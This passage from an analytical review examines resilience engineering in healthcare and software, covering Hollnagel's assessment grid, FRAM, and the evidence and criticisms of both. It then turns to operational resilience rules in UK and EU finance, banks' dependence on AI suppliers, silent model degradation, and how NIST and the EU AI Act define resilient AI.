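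| Learning | 86.11% | What the department learns from, and what it aims to change (3 out of 4 each) |
| Responding | 61.56% | Verifying that the response plan works (1 out of 4) |
| Anticipating | 56.25% | Strategy (1 out of 4) |
| Monitoring | 33.93% | Relevance of indicators, and how often staff measure them (1 out of 4 each) |

The right-hand column is the useful part for the department because it shows staff that they should test their response plan and choose better indicators. A manager who saw only the percentages would know that monitoring was weak but not how to improve it.

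Chuang and colleagues also calculated a single score for the whole department, 33.29%, which is lower than all four of the scores that went into it. The reason is geometrical. They plotted the topics of each potential as spokes on a radar chart, joined the points, and took the enclosed area as a percentage of the largest possible area. For n topics with scores s₁ to sₙ out of 4, this comes to

score = (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + sₙs₁) / 16n

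They then plotted the four results on another chart and calculated its area in the same way. Each step multiplies neighbouring scores, so middling answers produce a low overall result. A department that scored 2 out of 4 on every question would get 25% for each potential and 6.25% overall.

The order of the topics on the chart also affects the score. Suppose a potential has six topics, three scoring 4 and three scoring 1. If the high scores are next to one another, the potential scores about 44%. If high and low scores alternate, it scores 25%, even though the department's answers are the same. Chuang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and told users to keep the order fixed.

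The monitoring score is also miscalculated. The published ratings for its seven topics are 4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, for which the formula gives 44.64%, not the published 33.93%. The lower figure results if the calculation omits the triangle between the last topic and the first. Correcting it would make the overall score about 37%, but monitoring would still be the weakest potential, so the practical advice would not change.

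The researchers warned against relying on that overall score. They said chief executives may like such a score because it makes the world look simple, and called this "a dangerous illusion". Hollnagel designed the grid to follow one organization over time, not to rate a unit or rank several. A department might find that its indicators are poor, replace them, and repeat the questions a year later. Comparing the two sets of answers means little if the interviewer, the questions or the kind of staff interviewed have changed.

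Even a carefully built profile may measure something only loosely related to resilience. Patriarca describes a grid for a neuroanaesthesia department whose questions about anticipation included how interested staff were in research projects in their field and how much they knew about them. Junior doctors scored higher than senior staff, and Patriarca treats their up-to-date knowledge as a reason to expect them to foresee problems better. That may be true, but it would take evidence that doctors who follow research foresee more problems in the operating theatre.

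### Studying ordinary work

People who fill in a grid describe how they think their organization works. Researchers find out what people actually do by watching them, interviewing them about particular tasks, and modeling the work. The best-known technique is Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts describe each activity by six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what time limits apply, and what controls it. They then connect two activities when what one produces serves as one of the other five aspects of the second.

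Patriarca's example follows patients through brain surgery. After the operation, an anaesthetist removes the breathing tube. The anaesthesia report can't be completed until this is done, so a late removal delays the report. Suppose that patients wake at different speeds and that the ward won't accept a patient without the report. On most days, small delays cause no trouble. But if two patients wake slowly while the next operation is waiting for the room, the same small delays could add up and lead to a patient being moved in a hurry. This is an example of "functional resonance", in which ordinary variations in several activities reinforce one another.

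Analysts first used FRAM to investigate aircraft accidents and later applied it to normal work in factories, shipping and hospitals. The method helps analysts find connections that written procedures leave out. It does not normally produce a probability. Patriarca notes that tracing every connection by hand becomes impractical in a large system.

Herrera and colleagues describe a less formal approach at American Airlines, where the safety department observes everyday operations, collects data on what goes well, and compares how its staff imagine work is done with how crews actually do it.

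### Learning from software incidents

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* applied resilience engineering to the software behind large internet businesses. The SNAFUcatchers were a consortium of Etsy (an online marketplace), IBM, IEX (a stock exchange) and Ohio State University. In March 2017, about twenty people met in New York, where a snowstorm named Stella stranded many of them. Each company's engineers presented a recent anomaly, a disturbance that could have taken their service down, and the others questioned them in detail. University researchers who had spent weeks observing the companies guided the discussion.

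The report is based on the observation that engineers never see running software directly. They see text and graphs on a screen, infer what must be happening behind it, and act through a keyboard. Each engineer therefore works from a mental model of the system, which is always incomplete and goes out of date as the system changes. An anomaly often surprises engineers because it exposes an error in their mental models.

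In one incident, engineers tried to set up a single test server, but the installation failed because the available version of Apache, the program that answers requests for web pages, was incompatible with a new application. They changed the installation instructions to require the newest version. They didn't know that an automatic process applied the same instructions to several hundred working servers every ten minutes. The new version would not start on those servers. The servers failed in stages, so the engineers had to diagnose the fault while working out how many more failures they could tolerate. Their monitoring tools also failed because they depended on Apache.

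The service stayed up on a few servers whose automatic updates were broken. The engineers restarted the rest, though clearing up all the effects took several hours. Both their skill and the accidental defect helped. This complicates the advice to learn from what goes right, because someone looking only for the cause of the success might conclude that broken updates improve resilience. A better lesson would be to stop one faulty instruction from reaching every server at once, perhaps by updating a small group first.

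Another company's main server became so slow that simple commands took minutes. A program that collected activity records had stalled, and the records were backing up. The company also used software to record every command its engineers typed, partly so that they could reconstruct incidents afterwards. Each command now had to wait while this software tried to write its record, which made the incident harder to fix. In the remaining case, the service that had failed was the one engineers normally used to change the system's configuration, so they used a fallback they had prepared earlier.

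In all three incidents, the fault affected something the engineers needed for the repair. A diagram of the customer-facing service probably would not have shown these connections. The participants identified practical topics from the cases, including how to hold reviews that produce learning rather than blame, how to reduce the effort of coordinating many people during an incident, and how to display a system's state more clearly.

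The meeting has clear limits as evidence. Each team chose its own case, and in every case the response prevented or limited an outage. The meeting included no comparison with teams that failed. The engineers learned where hidden dependencies lay, but nobody measured whether their companies had fewer or shorter outages afterwards.

### Do these methods make work safer?

Healthcare has the most systematic evidence. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) screened 1,365 publications and found 12 studies that had used the grid. Eight were qualitative, three used mixed methods, and one was a quantitative survey. All 12 reported that the grid was useful for understanding how staff manage complex work, and all identified things to improve. Only two reported that anyone had made the improvements.

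Only one of the 12, from a Canadian emergency department, repeated the assessment, although the grid is mainly meant for following change over time. Its staff discussed the four potentials in monthly meetings, chose performance measures, and linked them to an action plan. None of the benefits that Safi and colleagues list is a change in accident or injury rates, and they concluded that researchers had not measured benefits systematically. Reviews of this kind usually don't assess the quality of the studies, and this one didn't either, so the unanimous approval carries little weight.

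*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a wider range of methods but left out FRAM because others had already reviewed it. The review covered 22 articles describing 16 tools, selected from 5,298 records. Seventeen of the articles reported empirical studies (five quantitative, five qualitative and seven mixed-methods), most of them descriptive. Researchers mainly examined whether a tool gave insight into everyday work and whether it improved staff wellbeing, and few examined patient outcomes.

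A typical tool is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report colleagues' good work and a small team looks for lessons in the reports. In a British children's intensive care unit, 93% of staff who answered a survey agreed that such reporting can improve morale, and 87% that it can improve care, though these figures measure opinion. Staff at a French children's hospital were similarly positive, but none of the changes researchers recorded there was statistically significant.

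Some studies measured outcomes closer to safety. One British children's unit sent positive feedback to staff who prescribed antibiotics especially well or gave them promptly. Use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%, and use of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, fell by 17.6%. These changes in treatment could benefit patients by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria, but they are not a measure of harm avoided.

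The most striking result came from a British acute medical unit, where staff examined cases that had gone well and tried to make the factors that helped more consistent. Birkeli and colleagues report that the cardiac arrest rate fell from 4.3 per 100 to 1.1 per 1,000, which they call a reduction of more than 50%. The printed figures imply a fall of about 97%. If both rates were per 1,000, which seems more likely, the fall would be about 74%. Either would be a large improvement, but different patients, extra staff or another safety project could also have caused a change in a single unit. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the unit with similar ones that did not use the method.

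Advocates reply that conventional methods have not done well either. *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* (2017) put the rate of harm to patients at about 10% and argued that it had stopped falling, partly because policymakers design improvements around how they imagine work is done. That is a good reason to try something else, but it does not show that resilience methods would lower the rate, and they need the same kind of test as any other intervention.

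Progress towards such tests has been slow. In *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016) observed that the philosophy was clear but that people had been slow to apply it to improving care. Nine years later, Herrera and colleagues still called for more solid evidence that specific management measures improve everyday work. Evidence can be even scarcer outside healthcare. Herrera and colleagues found that publications on shipping seldom included empirical data.

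For now, the evidence supports using these methods to find problems, but not the claim that adopting them reduces accidents.

### The main criticisms

Nancy Leveson, who had co-edited the field's founding book, became one of the strongest critics of Safety-II. In *Safety III*, a 2020 paper, she argued that Hollnagel's account of traditional safety work bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for decades. Aircraft designers, for example, analyse hazards before anything is built, rather than only removing causes after accidents, and they design the aircraft to work safely under the conditions it will meet. On this view, engineers have long designed for what goes right, and Safety-II presents that practice as new.

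Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, treats safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable. Engineers identify the hazardous states that could lead to such losses and design controls over them. These controls cover equipment, people and management throughout the system's life. Leveson also wants designers to leave operators room to respond flexibly to unforeseen events. This continues her 2006 argument that people must name the property they want to keep under control.

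Leveson's objection is convincing for aerospace engineering, but Hollnagel's description fits hospitals better. Birkeli and colleagues describe incident reporting as a cornerstone of the traditional approach to patient safety, but note that staff leave many incidents unreported and that most reporting systems do little to promote learning. A hospital department that mainly investigates reported errors could gain a great deal from watching normal work, and just as much from analysing hazards before it buys a new system, as Leveson argues.

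The dispute also exposes a weak step in Hollnagel's reasoning. He argued that if more things go right, fewer must go wrong, since nothing can succeed and fail at once. This holds only if the total stays the same. A hospital that harms 10 of 1,000 patients one year and 12 of 1,200 the next has 198 more successes but also two more injured patients. A single procedure can also succeed by one standard and fail by another, as when a patient gets a scan on time but receives too much radiation. An organization that counts successes therefore still has to decide which losses to prevent.

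Researchers inside the field also complain of vagueness. Herrera and colleagues ask whether "resilience" will become meaningless as its uses multiply, and they see growing confusion between resilience and Safety-II. They also observe that the field depends heavily on a few prominent thinkers whose work often does not connect. They argue that tension between different views encourages discussion and drives progress. That can be true of ideas, but the differences make the evidence difficult to combine. In the studies that Safi and colleagues reviewed, one team added a fifth category for individual resilience, and another put 23 of its 37 questions under responding and only three under anticipating, so two hospitals that both report using the grid may have measured quite different things.

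A defender of the grid can reply that it needs to fit each workplace and was never meant for comparisons. This is consistent with Hollnagel's intentions, but it doesn't show whether a better profile predicts better performance. *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction* (2025) acknowledges that the grid measures potential resilience, not resilience itself. Researchers could test the link by assessing several departments, waiting for the next computer failure or surge of patients, and checking whether those with stronger profiles coped better. The outcomes that Safi and colleagues list include no such check.

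Praise for improvisation may also excuse poor design. The nurse who works around a creased wristband that won't scan deserves credit, but if her managers record the episode as an example of resilience, they may feel less pressure to buy better wristbands. Herrera and colleagues cite Dekker's warning against assuming that local adaptations promote safety. In fishing, for instance, people may defend flexibility because they accept danger as part of the job.

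Studying ordinary work need not lead to this result. The same observation reveals both the nurse's skill and the faulty wristband, and a manager can act on both. Whether that happens depends on who receives the findings. Safi and colleagues found that most uses of the grid stayed within one unit and lacked strong support from senior managers, who are usually the people with the authority and money to replace bad equipment.

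## Resilience as continuity of service in financial and infrastructure regulation

Hospitals can choose whether to use Hollnagel's assessment grid, but British banks must follow resilience rules that took effect on 31 March 2022. Each bank must identify the services its customers cannot do without, set a limit on the disruption to each, and be able to stay within that limit. Regulators use the term "operational resilience" for a firm's ability to keep important services going through disruption. The European Union has placed comparable duties on financial firms and on operators of infrastructure such as power grids and waterworks.

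These regimes all start from a named service or operation. That removes one weakness of Hollnagel's definitions, which never specified who decides what the "required operations" are.

### The official definitions

The Basel Committee (2021), which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued principles to help banks withstand pandemics, cyber incidents, technology failures and natural disasters, on the premise that banks cannot prevent every hazard. The core of its definition of operational resilience, as quoted by the Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, is "the ability of a bank to deliver critical operations through disruption". *Principles for operational resilience*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, adds that a bank should be able to identify threats, protect itself, respond and adapt, and the full definition also includes recovering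 and learning.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) share responsibility for the UK rules. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. They define operational resilience as the ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruption, and they apply the term to individual firms and to the financial sector as a whole.

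The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, defines digital operational resilience as a financial firm's ability to build, assure and review its operational integrity and reliability. The firm needs technology, its own or a supplier's, that keeps its systems secure and supports the continuity and quality of its financial services, including during disruptions. This definition treats reliability as part of resilience, although engineers usually distinguish the two.

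The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers operators that governments identify as critical in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. It defines resilience as the ability to prevent, protect against, respond to, resist, mitigate, absorb, accommodate and recover from an incident. The definition does not mention learning or adapting.

SP 800-160 volume 2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is guidance for engineers, not law. NIST defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, stresses, attacks or compromises affecting systems that depend on computers and networks. NIST is mainly concerned with intelligent opponents, and it advises engineers to assume that attackers already control part of the system and will change their methods. In *Cyber Resilience in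 Next-Generation Networks*, Farooq and Zhu (2026) set a similar aim for mobile networks, which should "anticipate, withstand, and adapt" as adversaries change.

The regimes can be compared using Woods's four meanings of resilience (rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability):

| Regime | What has to continue | Which of Woods's meanings it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | A bank's critical operations | Robustness and rebound, with some sustained adaptability through learning |
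| UK rules | Important business services, within a limit set in advance | Robustness to severe but plausible scenarios, rebound within the limit, and some sustained adaptability through learning |
| DORA | Financial services that depend on technology, and their quality | Mainly robustness and rebound |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Essential services such as electricity and water | Mainly robustness and rebound |
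| NIST guidance | Missions and businesses that depend on computer systems | Robustness, rebound and sustained adaptability against changing attackers |

None of these frameworks makes graceful extensibility, the ability to extend performance when something happens that no plan covers, a core requirement. The terms "adapt" and "accommodate" could include it, but a supervisor can check a recovery time much more easily than an ability to handle unforeseen events.

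### How the UK method works

A hypothetical bank uses an AI model bought from a supplier to score customers' money transfers for signs of fraud. Staff check the transfers it flags before the money moves.

The bank must first identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. The FCA's *SYSC 15A* (2024), the relevant chapter of its rulebook, lists factors to consider, including how many clients use the service, how vulnerable those clients are, how urgently they need it and whether they could get it elsewhere. Transfers readily qualify because a customer whose rent is due today cannot easily switch banks in time to pay it.

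Next, the bank maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs. The fraud model, its supplier and the staff who check flagged transfers all belong on this map.

The bank must then set an impact tolerance before any disruption occurs. The FCA (2021) defines this as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". Firms must measure it by a length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics". For example, the bank might decide that no legitimate transfer should arrive more than 24 hours late.

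The wording also determines whose interests count. The corresponding limit in the Basel principles is the disruption a bank is willing to accept. In the FCA's *Building operational resilience*, it is the first point at which disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or put market integrity at risk. A bank might accept a three-day delay even if it left some customers unable to buy food.

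The bank must then test itself against severe but plausible scenarios. The law firm Browne Jacobson stresses that firms have to consider a range of adverse circumstances. In one scenario, our bank loses the fraud model for several days. It falls back on an older set of fixed rules that flags 3% of transfers, compared with 0.5% for the model. Its staff can check 2,000 transfers a day.

On an ordinary day, customers make 60,000 transfers and the old rules flag 1,800 of them. The staff can check 2,000 a day, so they keep up. On payday, customers make 200,000 transfers and the rules flag 6,000, so 4,000 are still waiting at the end of the day. Clearing them takes two more days even if the staff check nothing else. The bank passes the test on an ordinary day but fails it on payday, which is why the FCA tells firms to take account of peak demand when they set a tolerance.

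Finally, the bank has to fix what the test revealed and then test again. It could train more staff to check transfers, or adjust the old rules so that they flag only 1%, though they would then miss more fraud.

Under FCA guidance, firms should generally not meet a tolerance if doing so would break another rule or increase the risk of harm to clients. For example, the bank could meet its 24-hour limit by releasing every unchecked transfer at midnight, but this would mainly benefit fraudsters.

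Banks have found all this difficult to put into practice. Finextra's *Bank regulators warn over operational resilience challenges* reported that, in an early 2023 assessment, banks' measures under the Basel principles varied in maturity between banks and countries. The assessors singled out mapping dependencies and setting tolerances as challenges. Both come before testing, so a bank that does them badly may pass its tests without learning much.

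### Can scenarios prepare a firm for surprise?

A firm can test only against scenarios that somebody has imagined, so a successful test is evidence of robustness. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* asks ordinary firms to consider "severe" scenarios and holds payment systems and other market infrastructures to "extreme" ones, but making the scenario worse does not change what a successful test shows.

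The method handles surprise better than this suggests, because an impact tolerance applies whatever the cause of the disruption. Our bank's fallback replaces the fraud model after a fire, a bankruptcy, a cyberattack or an event that nobody on the planning team had considered.

In one such case, in June 2026, US authorities asked Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to block foreign users from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays Financial Times reporting, Anthropic could not block only foreigners and had to cut off all users. The authorities had lifted the restrictions by July. Few banks are likely to have rehearsed this exact event, but a bank that had practised working for a month without its main model would have been ready for it. A bank whose only plan was to switch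 to another American supplier would have had no fallback if the authorities had restricted that supplier too.

Scenario planning fails when the event also defeats the fallback. Suppose fraudsters discover that the old rules a bank falls back on ignore transfers below £500, and start splitting their thefts into smaller amounts. The bank now needs someone who notices the pattern, has the authority to change the rules that night, and can find people to do the extra checking. Woods would call this capacity to adapt "graceful extensibility". A regulator could ask about these resources, or run an exercise without telling staff what will fail, but would still not know how the staff would handle an event that surprised the regulator too.

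### Why AI falls under these rules

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the University of Oxford, explains why the rules apply to AI even though they don't mention it. Under DORA, an AI system that supports a financial service is information and communication technology, so the usual duties on testing, incident reporting and suppliers apply to it. In the UK, it is a resource the service depends on, so a firm has to map and test it like any other.

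The FCA takes the same view. It published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 and proposed no new rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that, for resilience, the FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand their reliance on suppliers, including on a single model. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Near-misses matter because a firm that catches an AI error in time has no outage to report, even though the same error may be about to reach another firm.

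Shelby's main argument is that much AI governance concerns something other than continuity of service. Instruments such as the EU AI Act cover whether a system is safe, fair, transparent and well documented, while operational resilience rules cover whether the service continues when the system fails. A lender could have an accurate, fair and carefully documented model and still be unable to lend if its supplier withdrew it. Shelby adds that different departments usually handle the two sets of duties and rarely share a register, so a firm may examine a model for fairness without recording which service depends on it. This is plausible, but he offers no data on how common it is.

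He also presents UK authorities as already closing this gap, partly through a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models) that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued in May 2026. They warned that current frontier models already exceed a skilled practitioner's cyber capabilities, and work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They told firms to fix software vulnerabilities faster, limit the ways into their networks, manage cyber risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly.

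The statement gives only limited support to Shelby's claim. It concerns attackers' use of AI, and its section on third parties is about weaknesses that attackers could exploit in outside software and services. It does not address what a bank should do if the company supplying its model fails or changes the model. In a footnote, the authorities also state that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The FCA's October guidance is more relevant to a firm's own dependence on AI.

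### A service that stays available and becomes wrong

Shelby's most useful contribution is about silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering on time but its answers become less correct. The cause may be a change in the data the model receives or a supplier's change to the model itself. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will not detect this. Engineers of distributed computer systems call a similar problem "grey failure", where a component only partly works.

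Shelby's example is a model that makes credit decisions for a lender entering a new customer segment. As the mix of applicants gradually changes, the model still scores every application quickly, but its scores become miscalibrated for the new customers, meaning that its risk estimates no longer match how often they fail to repay. If the lender's impact tolerance is only a maximum length of outage, the lender records no breach.

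Suppose the lender decides 500 applications each working day and tolerates an outage of up to two days, which would delay 1,000 decisions. Suppose also that the change in applicants raises the error rate by one percentage point each week. That causes 25 extra wrong decisions in the first week, 50 in the second and 225 in the ninth. The nine-week total is 1,125, which is more than the number of decisions the outage would have delayed, and each person who received a wrong decision is probably worse off than someone who waited two days.

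Shelby wants firms to extend their tolerances to cover correctness. They would watch for changes in the inputs, regularly give the model test cases with known answers, and set in advance the level of error at which the service counts as failed. Crossing that level would trigger the fallback.

For credit, the hardest part is measuring the model's error. The lender learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can detect a change in its applicants at once, but this does not prove that the decisions are worse, since the model may handle the new applicants well. A cautious lender could have experienced staff review a random sample of applications each week. The staff might also be wrong, but if they increasingly disagreed with the model's decisions, the lender would have a reason to investigate before the loans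 went bad.

A firm that buys its model has less information about it than one that builds its own. Shelby acknowledges that outsiders cannot inspect a bought model closely and that its supplier may change it without notice. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October 2026, suggests that many firms are in this position. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Firms were also more likely to check systems before deployment than to monitor them afterwards, when silent degradation would appear.

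The law gives firms more scope to set a correctness test than Shelby's account might suggest. The FCA's definition allows measures other than time, and the factors it lists for setting a tolerance include any loss of the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of data. DORA's definition includes the quality of financial services as well as their continuity. A firm could therefore set a limit on wrong decisions now. But the UK rules don't clearly require this, and a firm might argue that a service which answers every request has suffered no "disruption".

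The credit example also fits the UK rules poorly because most people can apply to another lender, and few suffer intolerable harm if a loan decision takes two days. Under the FCA's factors, a lender might reasonably conclude that making new loans is not an important business service and so needs no impact tolerance, in hours or in errors. Silent degradation fits the rules better when the model is part of an urgent service, as the fraud model is at our invented bank. If that model slowly stopped recognizing a new kind of theft, the bank would still process both legitimate and fraudulent transfers on time.

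One could also object that a drifting model is an ordinary quality problem, which banks already handle under the PRA's expectations on model risk. Shelby agrees that model risk and resilience overlap and recommends that firms use the same monitoring for both. Treating drift as a resilience problem adds a decision about how to keep the service running. If fraud scores become unreliable, a model-risk team may start building a better model, but customers still need to make transfers in the meantime.

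### Substitutes and fallbacks

Shelby proposes a five-step AI Resilience Framework based on these ideas. Under it, a firm maps which services depend on AI, sorts those dependencies by how important and replaceable they are, extends its tolerances to cover correctness, prepares fallbacks, and examines its total reliance on each supplier.

The sorting step uses three classes. An AI component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced form, for example with fixed rules or human staff, within the impact tolerance. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative. Combining these classes with the component's importance to the service gives four tiers:

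| Tier | Importance of the AI component | Can the service continue without it? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan an exit, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Yes, with a substitute or in reduced form | Set a tolerance for running without it, and rehearse |
| 3 | Low | No | Monitor it, and prevent it from spreading into critical services |
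| 4 | Low | Yes, with a substitute | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The preprint's tier table does not assign a tier to a component that is of low importance and only degradable, though tier 4 seems the natural choice.

Two of Shelby's examples show how a component can change tier without anyone altering the AI. In the first, a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers but keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the chatbot is in tier 2. If the firm later cuts those staff because the chatbot works so well, the dependency moves towards tier 1. In the second, a firm replaces fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If it switches off the old rules and has no other way to monitor payments, the model is in tier 1.

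The spare contact-centre staff are an example of Woods's capacity for maneuver, and they seem wasteful whenever the chatbot is working. Shelby writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts as a fallback only if there are enough people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability.

The framework is a sensible checklist, but so far only a proposal. Shelby's cases are illustrations, and he reports no trial in a real firm. He acknowledges that the tiers depend on qualitative judgement, and two managers could easily disagree about whether switching models takes "acceptable" effort. Much of the expected benefit depends on testing the fallbacks, so a firm that only fills in the table will gain little.

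### Dependence on a few suppliers

A firm can examine its own fallbacks, but it cannot see how many other firms plan to use the same ones. If a widely used model fails, every firm that depends on it is affected at once. Many may then turn to the same second supplier, which may not have enough computing capacity for all of them. Two models from different companies may also run in the same cloud, the rented computing that many firms use in place of their own data centres. If that cloud fails, the backup fails along with the original, like the hospital's two servers that received the same faulty update.

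A major cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems firms reported, and 53% of the most important ones. The three largest suppliers of models accessed online accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such suppliers, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79%. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three at 44% of reported model providers and 73% of cloud providers. Concentration has probably risen, but Legal 500 warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Most of the detailed results for 2026 come from only 105 firms.

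Market shares are also only a rough guide to risk, because a survey of supplier relationships counts a tool that drafts meeting notes the same way as one that screens payments. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, found that 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. These figures total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier. Some of them could perhaps switch in an emergency, but a firm that has a contract with a second supplier may not have tested its model in the service that failed. Lewis Silkin notes that firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, while only a minority had tested exit plans.

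No single bank can fix a weakness shared by the whole sector, so the UK created a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026) explains that the Treasury designates these suppliers, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed, particularly during a major incident.

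MPs on the Treasury Committee, who reported on AI in financial services in January 2026, criticized the Bank of England for a "wait and see" approach. In April, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected this description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Before the first designations, Shelby expected them to include major AI and cloud companies.

The UK's first critical third parties were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, designated from 13 July 2026 according to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The EU had already designated its own list under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. In November, the UK Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new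 UK CTPs*. Wraight (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, that this brought the total to nine.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated suppliers. Some banks reach these companies' models through a designated cloud, so the regulators can examine the resilience of part of the connection. But they oversee only the services they consider systemic. A model company can also change or withdraw a model that a bank depends on while the cloud keeps running normally. The government can designate more suppliers, but it expects the number to stay small. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, whether or not those suppliers are designated.

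## What AI law and standards mean by a resilient AI system

Bank supervisors focus on whether a service that customers need continues, while texts on trustworthy AI usually focus on the AI system and list the qualities it should have, including resilience. The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST, which also wrote the guidance on cyber resiliency. The framework defines resilience in two different ways. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, with its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires those systems to be "resilient" but doesn't define the word.

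### Withstanding, degrading and returning to normal

NIST lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework that explains these characteristics, counts a system as resilient if it can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes" in its environment or use, or if it can maintain its functions and structure through internal and external change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

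The next paragraph defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", which is rebound. The earlier paragraph describes something closer to robustness and graceful degradation.

Because of this difference, a supplier could choose whichever paragraph makes the invented hospital's scan tool count as resilient after a faulty update. Suppose the tool warns the radiologists and falls back to order of arrival, as designed, but nobody ever repairs the ranking. It is resilient under the earlier paragraph because it has degraded safely, but not under the later one because it has not returned to normal. Now suppose the tool shows a false ranking all afternoon until the supplier repairs it. It is resilient only under the later paragraph, because it has returned to normal but neither withstood the fault nor degraded safely.

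NIST's definition of robustness adds to the confusion, because a robust system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" is hard to distinguish from a resilient system's ability to maintain its functions through change. Yu and colleagues limit robustness to disturbances that analysts specified in advance, but NIST extends it to unanticipated uses. NIST explains that resilience also covers unexpected or adversarial use of the model or its data, but since robustness already includes unanticipated uses, adversarial use is the only clear addition.

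It makes more sense to treat security and resilience as overlapping than to treat one as part of the other. Both include recovery from attacks, but only resilience includes recovery from power cuts, and only security includes keeping attackers out. NIST describes the two as "related but distinct", then states that security includes resilience. Taken literally, this means that a system that cannot recover from a power cut is insecure, even if no attacker could get into it. NIST adds that security also covers recovery from attacks, but its definition of resilience already includes returning to normal after an attack.

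In practice, NIST's work on resilience is mostly about security. Its *AI Research* page on security and resilience, updated in August 2026, describes a classification of attacks on machine learning, a platform for testing models' vulnerabilities and defences, and a planned series of security controls. The page contains little about how a hospital's AI system could cope with a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

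### The source of NIST's wording, and its revision

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) adapts its passage about withstanding change and degrading safely from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness terms from two international standards bodies. It quotes the same vocabulary to define reliability and robustness, but gives no source for its sentence about returning to normal. The framework also draws on ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms, to describe an AI system, but its chapter on trustworthiness does not cite that standard for resilience.

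NIST says on its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the framework, but it gives no draft or date. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST lists these changes but does not mention resilience, so there is no public sign that the revision will reconcile the two definitions.

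In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile, a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure. The profile would be a good place to settle on one meaning of resilience, since many of these operators already have to keep essential services running.

The revised framework may appear under another name. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified that month, uses the new term but still lists the framework under its old title.

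### Accidents and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. If the invented hospital were in the EU, its scan tool would probably belong to the first group. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or has it developed, must meet these requirements.

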